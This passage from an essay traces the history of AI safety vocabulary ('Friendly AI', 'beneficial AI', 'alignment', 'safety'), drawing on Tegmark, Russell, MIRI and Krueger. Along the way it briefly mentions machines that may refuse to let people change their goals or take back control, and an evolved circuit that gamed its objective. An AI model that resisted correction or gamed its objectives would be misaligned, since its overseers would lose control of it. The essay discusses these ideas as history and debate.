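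The argument is strongest against plans to write down a goal once and leave a superintelligence to pursue it forever, and weaker against plans for a machine that keeps learning from people. Under Russell's proposal, nobody has to define a good universe, because the machine's objective is to satisfy people's preferences. But the machine must still identify people and their preferences in its model of the world, and Tegmark's example of the souls suggests that a better model might not contain them in the form its designers expected.

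The bibliography dblp lists Tegmark's paper among those of the AAAI's 2015 workshop on AI and ethics. He was therefore using "Friendly" with AI researchers outside the old community at about the time he was asking them to support "robust and beneficial" AI.

### Two names in one book

Tegmark (2017) wrote *Life 3.0* for the general public about how AI might change life on Earth and beyond. In the first chapter he sorted opinions about AGI by two questions: when it will arrive, if ever, and whether it will be good for humanity. "Digital utopians" like Larry Page expect it fairly soon and are confident it will be good. "Techno-skeptics" like Andrew Ng think it is so far away that worrying about it now is silly. Members of "the beneficial-AI movement", which Tegmark introduced through Russell, think a good outcome is possible but not guaranteed, and that safety research makes it more likely.

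"Beneficial AI" is here part of the name of a movement. Its members are distinguished by their worry about AI, but the name doesn't convey this, since the digital utopians also expect AI to be beneficial, and more confidently than anyone else. A name that mentioned the worry would have been more accurate, but Tegmark had spent three years trying not to sound alarming. He recalled that many AI researchers had kept quiet about their concerns for fear of seeming "alarmist technophobes", and that he and his colleagues gave the San Juan meeting "the most non-alarmist title we could come up with". He directly admits here that they chose words for their effect on researchers, though he is discussing the title of one conference and not the term "Friendly AI".

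Tegmark called the events of 2014 and 2015 "our FLI beneficial-AI campaign", after the Future of Life Institute. It began on 15 March 2014, when about thirty people met at his house near Boston and agreed that their first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. Tegmark, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek then wrote a newspaper article, which the New York Times and many other American papers rejected before the Huffington Post put it at the top of its front page. In *Prometheus Wired*, a hostile review of Tegmark's book in New Left Review, Impett warned against thinking that the AI safety movement had emerged organically and pointed to the wealthy industrialists in it. Tegmark's account partly supports this. He and his friends organised the campaign and a co-founder of Skype paid for the conference, but Russell had reached similar views before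 he met them.

"Friendly AI" has a different meaning in Tegmark's book. He included a table of definitions because he thought many arguments about AI came from people using one word in two ways, a complaint LessWrong's members had already made about "Friendly AI". The table defines the term as "Superintelligence whose goals are aligned with ours" and has no entry for "beneficial AI".

The full explanation is in the seventh chapter, and the Future of Life Institute published that part on its website on 29 August 2017 as *Friendly AI* (Tegmark, 2017). The institute used the older name as a heading seven months after leaving it out of the Asilomar principles.

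### From safeguarding humanity to aligning goals

Tegmark's 2014 and 2017 definitions of Friendly AI both concern superintelligence. In 2014 he defined a Friendly AI by its purpose, which was to protect humanity and its values. In 2017 he defined it by a match between the machine's goals and people's, using the language of alignment that had spread in the meantime. This let him separate two questions that he had treated as one in the 2014 paper, where he wrote that programming a friendly AI requires capturing "the meaning of life". In the 2017 book he first asked how to give a machine people's goals, and discussed what those goals should be later in the chapter.

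He divided the first question into three problems:

- **Learning our goals.** A car told to reach the airport as fast as possible might get its passenger there "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". The machine has to work out wishes that people never state, and Tegmark thought it might do so by inverse reinforcement learning. One observation is not enough. A firefighter who runs into a burning house and carries out a baby may have wanted to save him, but she may also have been cold or wanted exercise.
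- **Adopting our goals.** People know what politicians they dislike want, without wanting it themselves. A machine that is much less intelligent than people cannot understand their goals, and one that is much more intelligent may not let them change its own. If it improves quickly, the time in between might last only days or hours. An alternative is to make the machine corrigible first and install the right goals later.
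- **Retaining our goals.** Here Tegmark repeated the brain implant, the souls and the contraceptives from his 2014 paper, in much the same words. He added a new example, in which ants build a robot as intelligent as a person to help them make better anthills. He doubted that it would spend its life on anthills.

The division resembles the one Yudkowsky made in 2001 between learning what people would count as Friendly and wanting to learn it. Tegmark credited him with the name and called him an "AI-safety pioneer". But Tegmark thought nobody yet knew how to build a machine certain to keep human-friendly goals, or whether anyone could. He used "friendly AI" for the aim but doubted one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for thinking it achievable.

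According to sive.rs' reading notes on *Life 3.0*, Tegmark used both names with the same image, in which people building a hydroelectric dam flood an anthill without hating ants. He first wrote that the beneficial-AI movement wants to keep humanity from ending up like those ants. In the seventh chapter he used the ants again and concluded that any superintelligence should be a friendly AI. He used "beneficial AI" for the movement and "friendly AI" for the machine its members want.

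Tegmark did not keep strictly to this division. He also wrote of a conversation about "how to build beneficial AI", where the phrase means a kind of machine. He still used it as a broad, undefined term, and "friendly AI" as the narrower one. He used "beneficial" in the same broad sense in IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, where he said of the range of the institute's grants that making AI's impact on civilisation beneficial "can't be done with equations alone".

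### Habit, courtesy and audience

Habit explains Muehlhauser's use of the name well but doesn't explain Tegmark's well, since Tegmark is a physicist who came to the subject late and had not been writing "Friendly AI" for long. He reused passages from his paper in the book and could have carried the name over with them, but he also wrote a new definition, put it in a table and used the term as a heading, so he must have thought about it.

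Courtesy to Yudkowsky explains more. Tegmark named him as the originator in both texts, and a writer who discusses someone's idea has a reason to use that person's term for it. But courtesy does not explain why "Friendly AI" is missing from the text of the 2015 research agenda, where Russell, Tegmark and their colleagues could have mentioned it in a sentence.

Tegmark did not choose between "Friendly" and "beneficial" by audience. He used "Friendly" with AI researchers at the AAAI workshop and with the general public in *Life 3.0*, but he wrote "robust and beneficial" in his January 2015 essay for Edge, which was also for general readers. MIRI, by contrast, moved from its old term, "Friendly AI", to "beneficial". In March 2015 Benja Fallenstein, a researcher there, gave a talk to the American Physical Society titled *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence* (Fallenstein, 2015).

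The texts differ more clearly in how many people had to agree to them. Tegmark wrote "Friendly" in work he signed alone, where he could define the word himself. He used "beneficial" in the open letter, the agenda and the Edge essay promoting them, when he was asking thousands of people with different beliefs to support a common programme.

Tegmark does not seem to have explained why he used both names, so this reading depends on the pattern in his writing. It fits him better than it fits Russell, who used "beneficial" instead of "Friendly" for both the technical goal and the common cause.

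## How "alignment" and "safety" overtook both names

In 2017 Tegmark defined "friendly AI" as a superintelligence whose goals are "aligned" with people's. Many researchers were already using the newer term, "alignment", by itself. Within a few years "alignment" and "AI safety" were the usual names for the research. "Beneficial" remained mostly in mission statements, and "human-compatible" in the names of Russell's centre and book.

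### Who first wrote of "alignment"

In July 2025 a commenter on the linguistics blog Language Log credited the AI sense of "alignment" to Yudkowsky or someone in his circle. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had switched from "friendly AI" because its technical meaning was so far from the plain one that it confused people. The linguist Mark Liberman agreed in the blog's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, pointing to a lecture on the AI alignment problem that Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in 2016.

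Liberman added that sociologists had used the word in almost the same way much earlier. In 1976 Randall Stokes and John Hewitt wrote about misalignment between what people do and what their culture expects of them. The parallel is looser than he suggested, because Stokes and Hewitt studied the excuses and apologies people use to repair such a mismatch, while AI researchers want to prevent one.

In dated documents, Russell wrote about alignment before Yudkowsky did. In a comment for Edge, he warned that a machine's utility function might not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race" and named the "value alignment problem". The Future of Humanity Institute put the warning on its website. A bibliography dates the comment to 14 November 2014, though this is probably when the conversation he joined began. LessWrong's members were discussing the comment before the end of that month.

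MIRI followed on 23 December with *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), which announced a report by two of its researchers, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The report defined a smarter-than-human system as "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". The copy on MIRI's website cites papers dated 2015, so it may be a later revision, but an archived copy from 3 January 2015 already has the definition.

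According to one recollection from MIRI's side, Russell and MIRI were both looking for a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem" in 2014, and both disliked Bostrom's "the control problem". In this account, Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI's researchers liked it, and Russell and MIRI both began to use it in public. Paul Christiano, another early user of the word, also believed that Russell had chosen it.

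If the recollection is accurate, it is the closest thing to testimony that Russell deliberately replaced "Friendly", which he has not said in his own writing. But it is second-hand, from someone summarising a brief talk with Yudkowsky years later. Soares skimmed the summary and said it did not quite match his own memory.

Shapiro and Shachter wrote about "value alignment" between people and software agents in a 2002 AAAI paper, before Russell or MIRI used the term. Few researchers cited the paper, and nothing shows that Russell had it in mind. Russell probably introduced the word to the people who popularised it, chiefly MIRI and its readers.

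### A name for a technical problem

Russell used "beneficial" and "alignment" side by side in January 2015, in the slides for his talk at the San Juan meeting. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he proposed that the field aim for "Provably* beneficial* AI", then asked "Yes, but how?" and went through several answers, such as sealing the machine off from the world or restricting it to answering questions. Value alignment came last and had the most technical content, including inverse reinforcement learning and the game between a person and a robot that he and his colleagues published the following year. He hoped for theorems about "probably approximately aligned learning", a play on the machine learning term "probably approximately correct learning".

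These slides use "beneficial" for what society should get and "value alignment" for what researchers should work on. Russell kept to this division. In an essay on provably beneficial AI for OpenMind, a website run by the Spanish bank BBVA, he wrote that the most likely source of trouble with very capable machines was "a failure of value alignment".

Soares and Fallenstein made the technical problem much more specific by asking how to build a machine that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the machine helps its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make. They thought the first question, which has little to do with ethics, had the most problems that researchers could already work on.

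One of their examples came from an experiment by Bird and Layzell in 2002. A program that evolved circuits by trial and error was meant to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It produced a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The program could not have found this trick in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing would not be enough for a machine whose plans go beyond its programmers' imagination.

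In another example, a designer wants to score a machine by how much diamond its surroundings contain after it acts. Defining diamond takes no moral philosophy, since it is carbon in a known arrangement. But the designer has described the goal in terms of atoms, and the machine may model the world in other terms, such as quantum physics, so someone has to identify the diamond in the machine's model. Tegmark had raised the same difficulty in 2014 using human souls. Diamonds, unlike souls, exist, so this example isolates the engineering problem.

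A researcher can work on alignment without any opinion about what would be good for humanity. Muehlhauser had complained that "beneficial" did not sound like serious mathematics and engineering, a problem "alignment" avoids. A MIRI staff member later explained that the institute preferred "alignment" because it kept attention on the design of systems, so that people could discuss technical questions without being drawn into arguments about bad actors or moral philosophy. "AI safety" and "beneficial AI" did not do this, because people also used both terms to cover misuse.

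As a noun, "alignment" can also name a team or a job, as when OpenAI made Jan Leike the head of its alignment team. "Beneficial" and "human-compatible" are adjectives, so putting them before "team" would describe the team itself rather than its work. "Alignment" also doesn't imply success, so alignment researchers can say that a system is badly aligned and still have done their job.

### How the word spread

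Soares (2015) brought the word "alignment" to the Future of Life Institute's readers in March 2015 with *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, which described the aim as smarter-than-human systems that are "reliably aligned with human interests". Christiano called his subject "AI control" until someone at MIRI suggested "alignment", and he renamed his blog accordingly between 2016 and 2018. Rohin Shah, then a student at Berkeley, started a newsletter on alignment in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum opened that July. Wikipedia's editors adopted the word in April 2020, and that October the writer Brian Christian published a popular book called *The Alignment Problem*.

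The main reason for the spread was probably a practical problem with language models rather than anything about the name. David Krueger, an AI researcher who had been a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, described the problem in his 2026 post *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, only to predict the next word of text from the internet. If a user typed a list of English fruit names with their French translations and left the last translation blank, GPT-3 could fill it in, but it did not follow plain instructions. The model already had the ability to do what users asked, but OpenAI had to train it further to get it to do so.

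Researchers who had thought it silly to talk about what a machine "wants" now had a product that depended on the question, and they needed a name for the solution. "Alignment" was available and could apply to both a chatbot and a superintelligence, whereas nobody could have credibly presented ChatGPT's predecessors as a solution to "Friendly AI."

In 2025 the AAAI, whose magazine had reprinted the "robust and beneficial" letter ten years earlier, invited papers for a special track on AI alignment at its 2026 conference. The topics in the invitation, reproduced in Language Log's *Alignment*, included learning people's preferences and controlling systems that surpass human intelligence, as well as security, regulation, the fair distribution of benefits and risks, and public participation in choosing values. By then the AAAI was using "alignment" for nearly everything the Future of Life Institute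 had put under "beneficial".

No published count compares the frequency of "Friendly AI", "beneficial AI", "human-compatible AI", "AI safety" and "AI alignment". Liberman counted scholarly search results for the bare word "alignment", which include the alignment of wheels, teeth and DNA sequences. His figure rose from 19,000 for 1970–74 to 1.22 million for 2010–14, then fell to 967,000 for 2020–24, just as the AI sense was becoming common, so such a count cannot detect the change. The claim that "alignment" and "safety" overtook the other names is based on the names of teams, forums, conferences and books, and on the impressions of people in the field. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on preventing AI from destroying humanity, and that "AI alignment" had overtaken it.

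### "Beneficial" as a company's mission

While researchers were settling on "alignment", companies adopted "beneficial". When Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015, they said it would develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded an association to discuss good practice. Its full name is the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, though nearly everyone calls it the Partnership on AI.

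In its 2018 charter, OpenAI commits to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and to trying to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself. It also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The short document uses "safe", "beneficial" and "value-aligned", and applies the last of these to a rival organisation instead of a machine.

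The Future of Life Institute had used "beneficial" to bring together people with different beliefs, and this worked so well that the word no longer distinguished them from one another. A year after Tegmark's book described a "beneficial-AI movement", OpenAI, which intended to build AGI, used the word in its charter. OpenAI's leaders could fairly say that they shared the movement's worries, but no one could tell from "beneficial" whether a speaker wanted to build AGI, study it, regulate it or stop it.

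The word "beneficial" kept some force as a promise. When Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, he accused it of abandoning its commitment to benefit humanity for profit, an accusation he could not have made against a company that had promised only good products.

The institute narrowed its own use of the term at its third conference, *Beneficial AGI 2019*, which began in Puerto Rico on 2 January 2019. The added "G" reflected the conference's focus on general intelligence, which had been one of several subjects at Asilomar.

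Ben Goertzel, who had distinguished his own approach from Friendly AI in 2002, was later associated with a series of Beneficial AGI summits, the first in Panama in 2024. He had opposed the institute's 2023 call for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and wanted many independent groups to develop AGI openly. He and the institute had each used the same name for meetings, though they disagreed about whether developers should slow down.

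### What the Institute and Russell call their work now

The Future of Life Institute still describes itself in terms of benefit, saying that it steers transformative technologies "towards benefitting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". The second half of that phrase would have been out of place in 2014 and 2015, when the institute worked hard to avoid sounding alarmed.

The Future of Life Institute's recent campaigns use stronger words. It publishes an AI Safety Index, which grades the leading developers on their precautions. "Safety" suits a report card better than "beneficial" would, because graders can check whether a company has an emergency plan but not whether its products will turn out to be good for the world. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and makes control a condition of lifting it, although Muehlhauser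 had worried in 2014 about how "control" would sound. The institute was now talking to the public about companies that already called their goals beneficial, so it needed words for a condition those companies had not met.

Russell, who signed the statement, also leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its name uses none of his earlier adjectives. "Ethical" is surprising, because he had written on a San Juan slide that the problem was not "Ethics of AI" but "common sense!" The name presumably appeals to two groups that had often distrusted each other, since "safe" is associated with researchers worried about loss of control and "ethical" with those working on discrimination and other present harms.

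Russell also still uses the word "alignment." When a writer for the magazine Noema suggested that researchers wanted to give machines one set of values for all peoples, he replied that nobody he knew "working on alignment" believed in such a set. He was speaking as a member of that field, though he still thought it dangerous to try to put any values into a machine.

### Complaints about "safety"

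In his first post, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger argues that people worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their subject respectable, by grouping it with problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere that discussed accidents with a cleaning robot.

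This is one insider's interpretation of other people's motives. It fits the 2015 research agenda, which used self-driving cars and a robot vacuum cleaner as examples, and Muehlhauser's reasons for preferring "AGI safety" in 2014. But people who wrote about cleaning robots may have thought that studying small accidents was the best way to understand large ones.

Krueger thought the strategy had partly succeeded and partly backfired. Yarin Gal, the other research director at the British institute, described his field as AI safety but did not use the label "AI existential safety" for himself. People had popularised "AI existential safety" because "AI safety" no longer made clear that they were worried about extinction. Others had distinguished "short-term" from "long-term" safety, which Krueger disliked because it assumed that extinction was far off.

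Krueger also said that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry had treated "safety" as another word for left-wing politics, and used this to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. This was easier because developers had focused some of their early safety work on racial and gender bias. Some organisations responded by talking about "AI security" instead, and in 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".

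In 2014, Yudkowsky predicted that technophiles would hear "safe" as the start of a campaign against technology. The hostility came a decade later, though Krueger attributed it more to arguments over bias than to nuclear power or modified crops. Krueger still thought people could tolerate "safety". BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, also warns students that the term is ambiguous.

### Complaints about "alignment"

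Krueger was much more worried about "alignment". A researcher had recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and he thought that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse. He considered the term dangerous because each confusion it causes makes the situation look better than it is.

People sometimes confuse a system being aligned with having evidence that it is. Developers train a model by trial and error and cannot determine its goals by reading its code. Krueger wrote that when they call a model very aligned, they mean it seems that way to them. He called the lack of evidence "the assurance problem" and thought it might be harder to solve than alignment itself. Yudkowsky had liked the name "high-assurance AI" for nearly the same reason.

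Another confusion comes from treating alignment as all or nothing. Existing systems misbehave, so they are only partly aligned, and nobody knows how much alignment would be enough for a machine that acts on its own. A translation app is useful even if it only does as it is told most of the time, but an agent that has taken over someone's affairs, with values slightly different from theirs, may not let them take control back.

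Krueger also objected that people treat "solving alignment" as equivalent to preventing disaster. He and his co-authors had argued in a paper on gradual disempowerment that AI systems could end up faithfully aligned with companies that care about profit and not about people, and that people could lose control of their society without any machine rebelling.

He did not quote developers making these mistakes, so his case depends on his experience of the field and on the logic of the distinctions, which are sound. The word can also sound alarming, since researchers report bad news as "misalignment", but a company is more likely to advertise the good news.

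*Branding*, the forum post in favour of "AGI safety", objected that people who hear "AI alignment" for the first time do not know what it means. The term also leaves out research on confining a machine, limiting its effects or building one without goals. MIRI's researchers sometimes counted such methods as alignment anyway, which helps explain how the word came to have several meanings.

### Whose wishes

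The deepest disagreement is about whether an aligned machine does what its owner wants or what is good. Soares and Fallenstein had defined "aligned" in terms of "beneficial goals". Nineteen months later, in July 2016, another MIRI research agenda used the word as shorthand for being aligned with the interests of a system's operators. Researchers at MIRI had come to think that a first powerful machine should carry out a few specific tasks safely, and that the question of what humanity ultimately wants could wait. One test problem was to have a machine make two strawberries identical down to the cellular level without disrupting anything else.

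Christiano preferred a narrow meaning that he called intent alignment, in which a machine is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. If it buys apples because it wrongly believes that its owner prefers them to oranges, it is aligned but mistaken. An article on Arbital, the website where Yudkowsky and others explained their ideas, defined alignment most broadly, as the whole subject of how to build advanced machines that lead to good outcomes in the real world. Christiano thought this far too broad, since almost everyone in AI believes that their work leads to good outcomes.

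His solution was to use "beneficial AI" for machines with good effects and keep "AI alignment" for the narrower problem of a machine's motives. His opponent in the argument wanted "alignment" to stay broad but said this would be the best choice on merit if everyone could agree to switch, which they did not. When another forum writer later polled people on Twitter, about half thought alignment meant making AI good and half thought it meant making AI do as intended. The writer compared the result to putting engine designers and navigation system makers in one field devoted to good cars, and proposed "aimability" and "goalcraft" as separate names.

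"Beneficial" would have kept the distinction clearer in one respect, because it refers to a system's effects on everybody and not just on the user. People can argue about whether a weapon that perfectly obeys a dictator is aligned, but hardly anyone would call it beneficial. The word's breadth also made it less useful to engineers, who can test whether a system follows instructions much more easily than whether it makes the world better.

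The people who promoted "beneficial" did not always keep the distinction. The 2015 letter did not specify whose wishes AI systems should follow, and Russell's definition leaves open how to weigh different people's preferences. A general switch to "beneficial" would have made it easier to ask whom a developer intended to benefit, but it would not have settled the question.

By the same second-hand account from MIRI's side, Yudkowsky feared that if "alignment" meant only obedience to whoever is in charge, idealistic young people would conclude that alignment research was for those who wanted to make AI useful to the powerful. He feared they would then look elsewhere for a way to make AI good for the world.

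A few people still prefer "friendly". A reader of Krueger's first post argued for the word from an ant's point of view. The difference in power makes humans unsafe for ants whatever their intentions, the reader wrote, so an ant gains little from knowing that a much more powerful being is "safe". The reader added that an ant doesn't care how well humans are aligned with its goals as long as they are friendly to ants, and liked "friendliness" because it describes an active choice to be kind.
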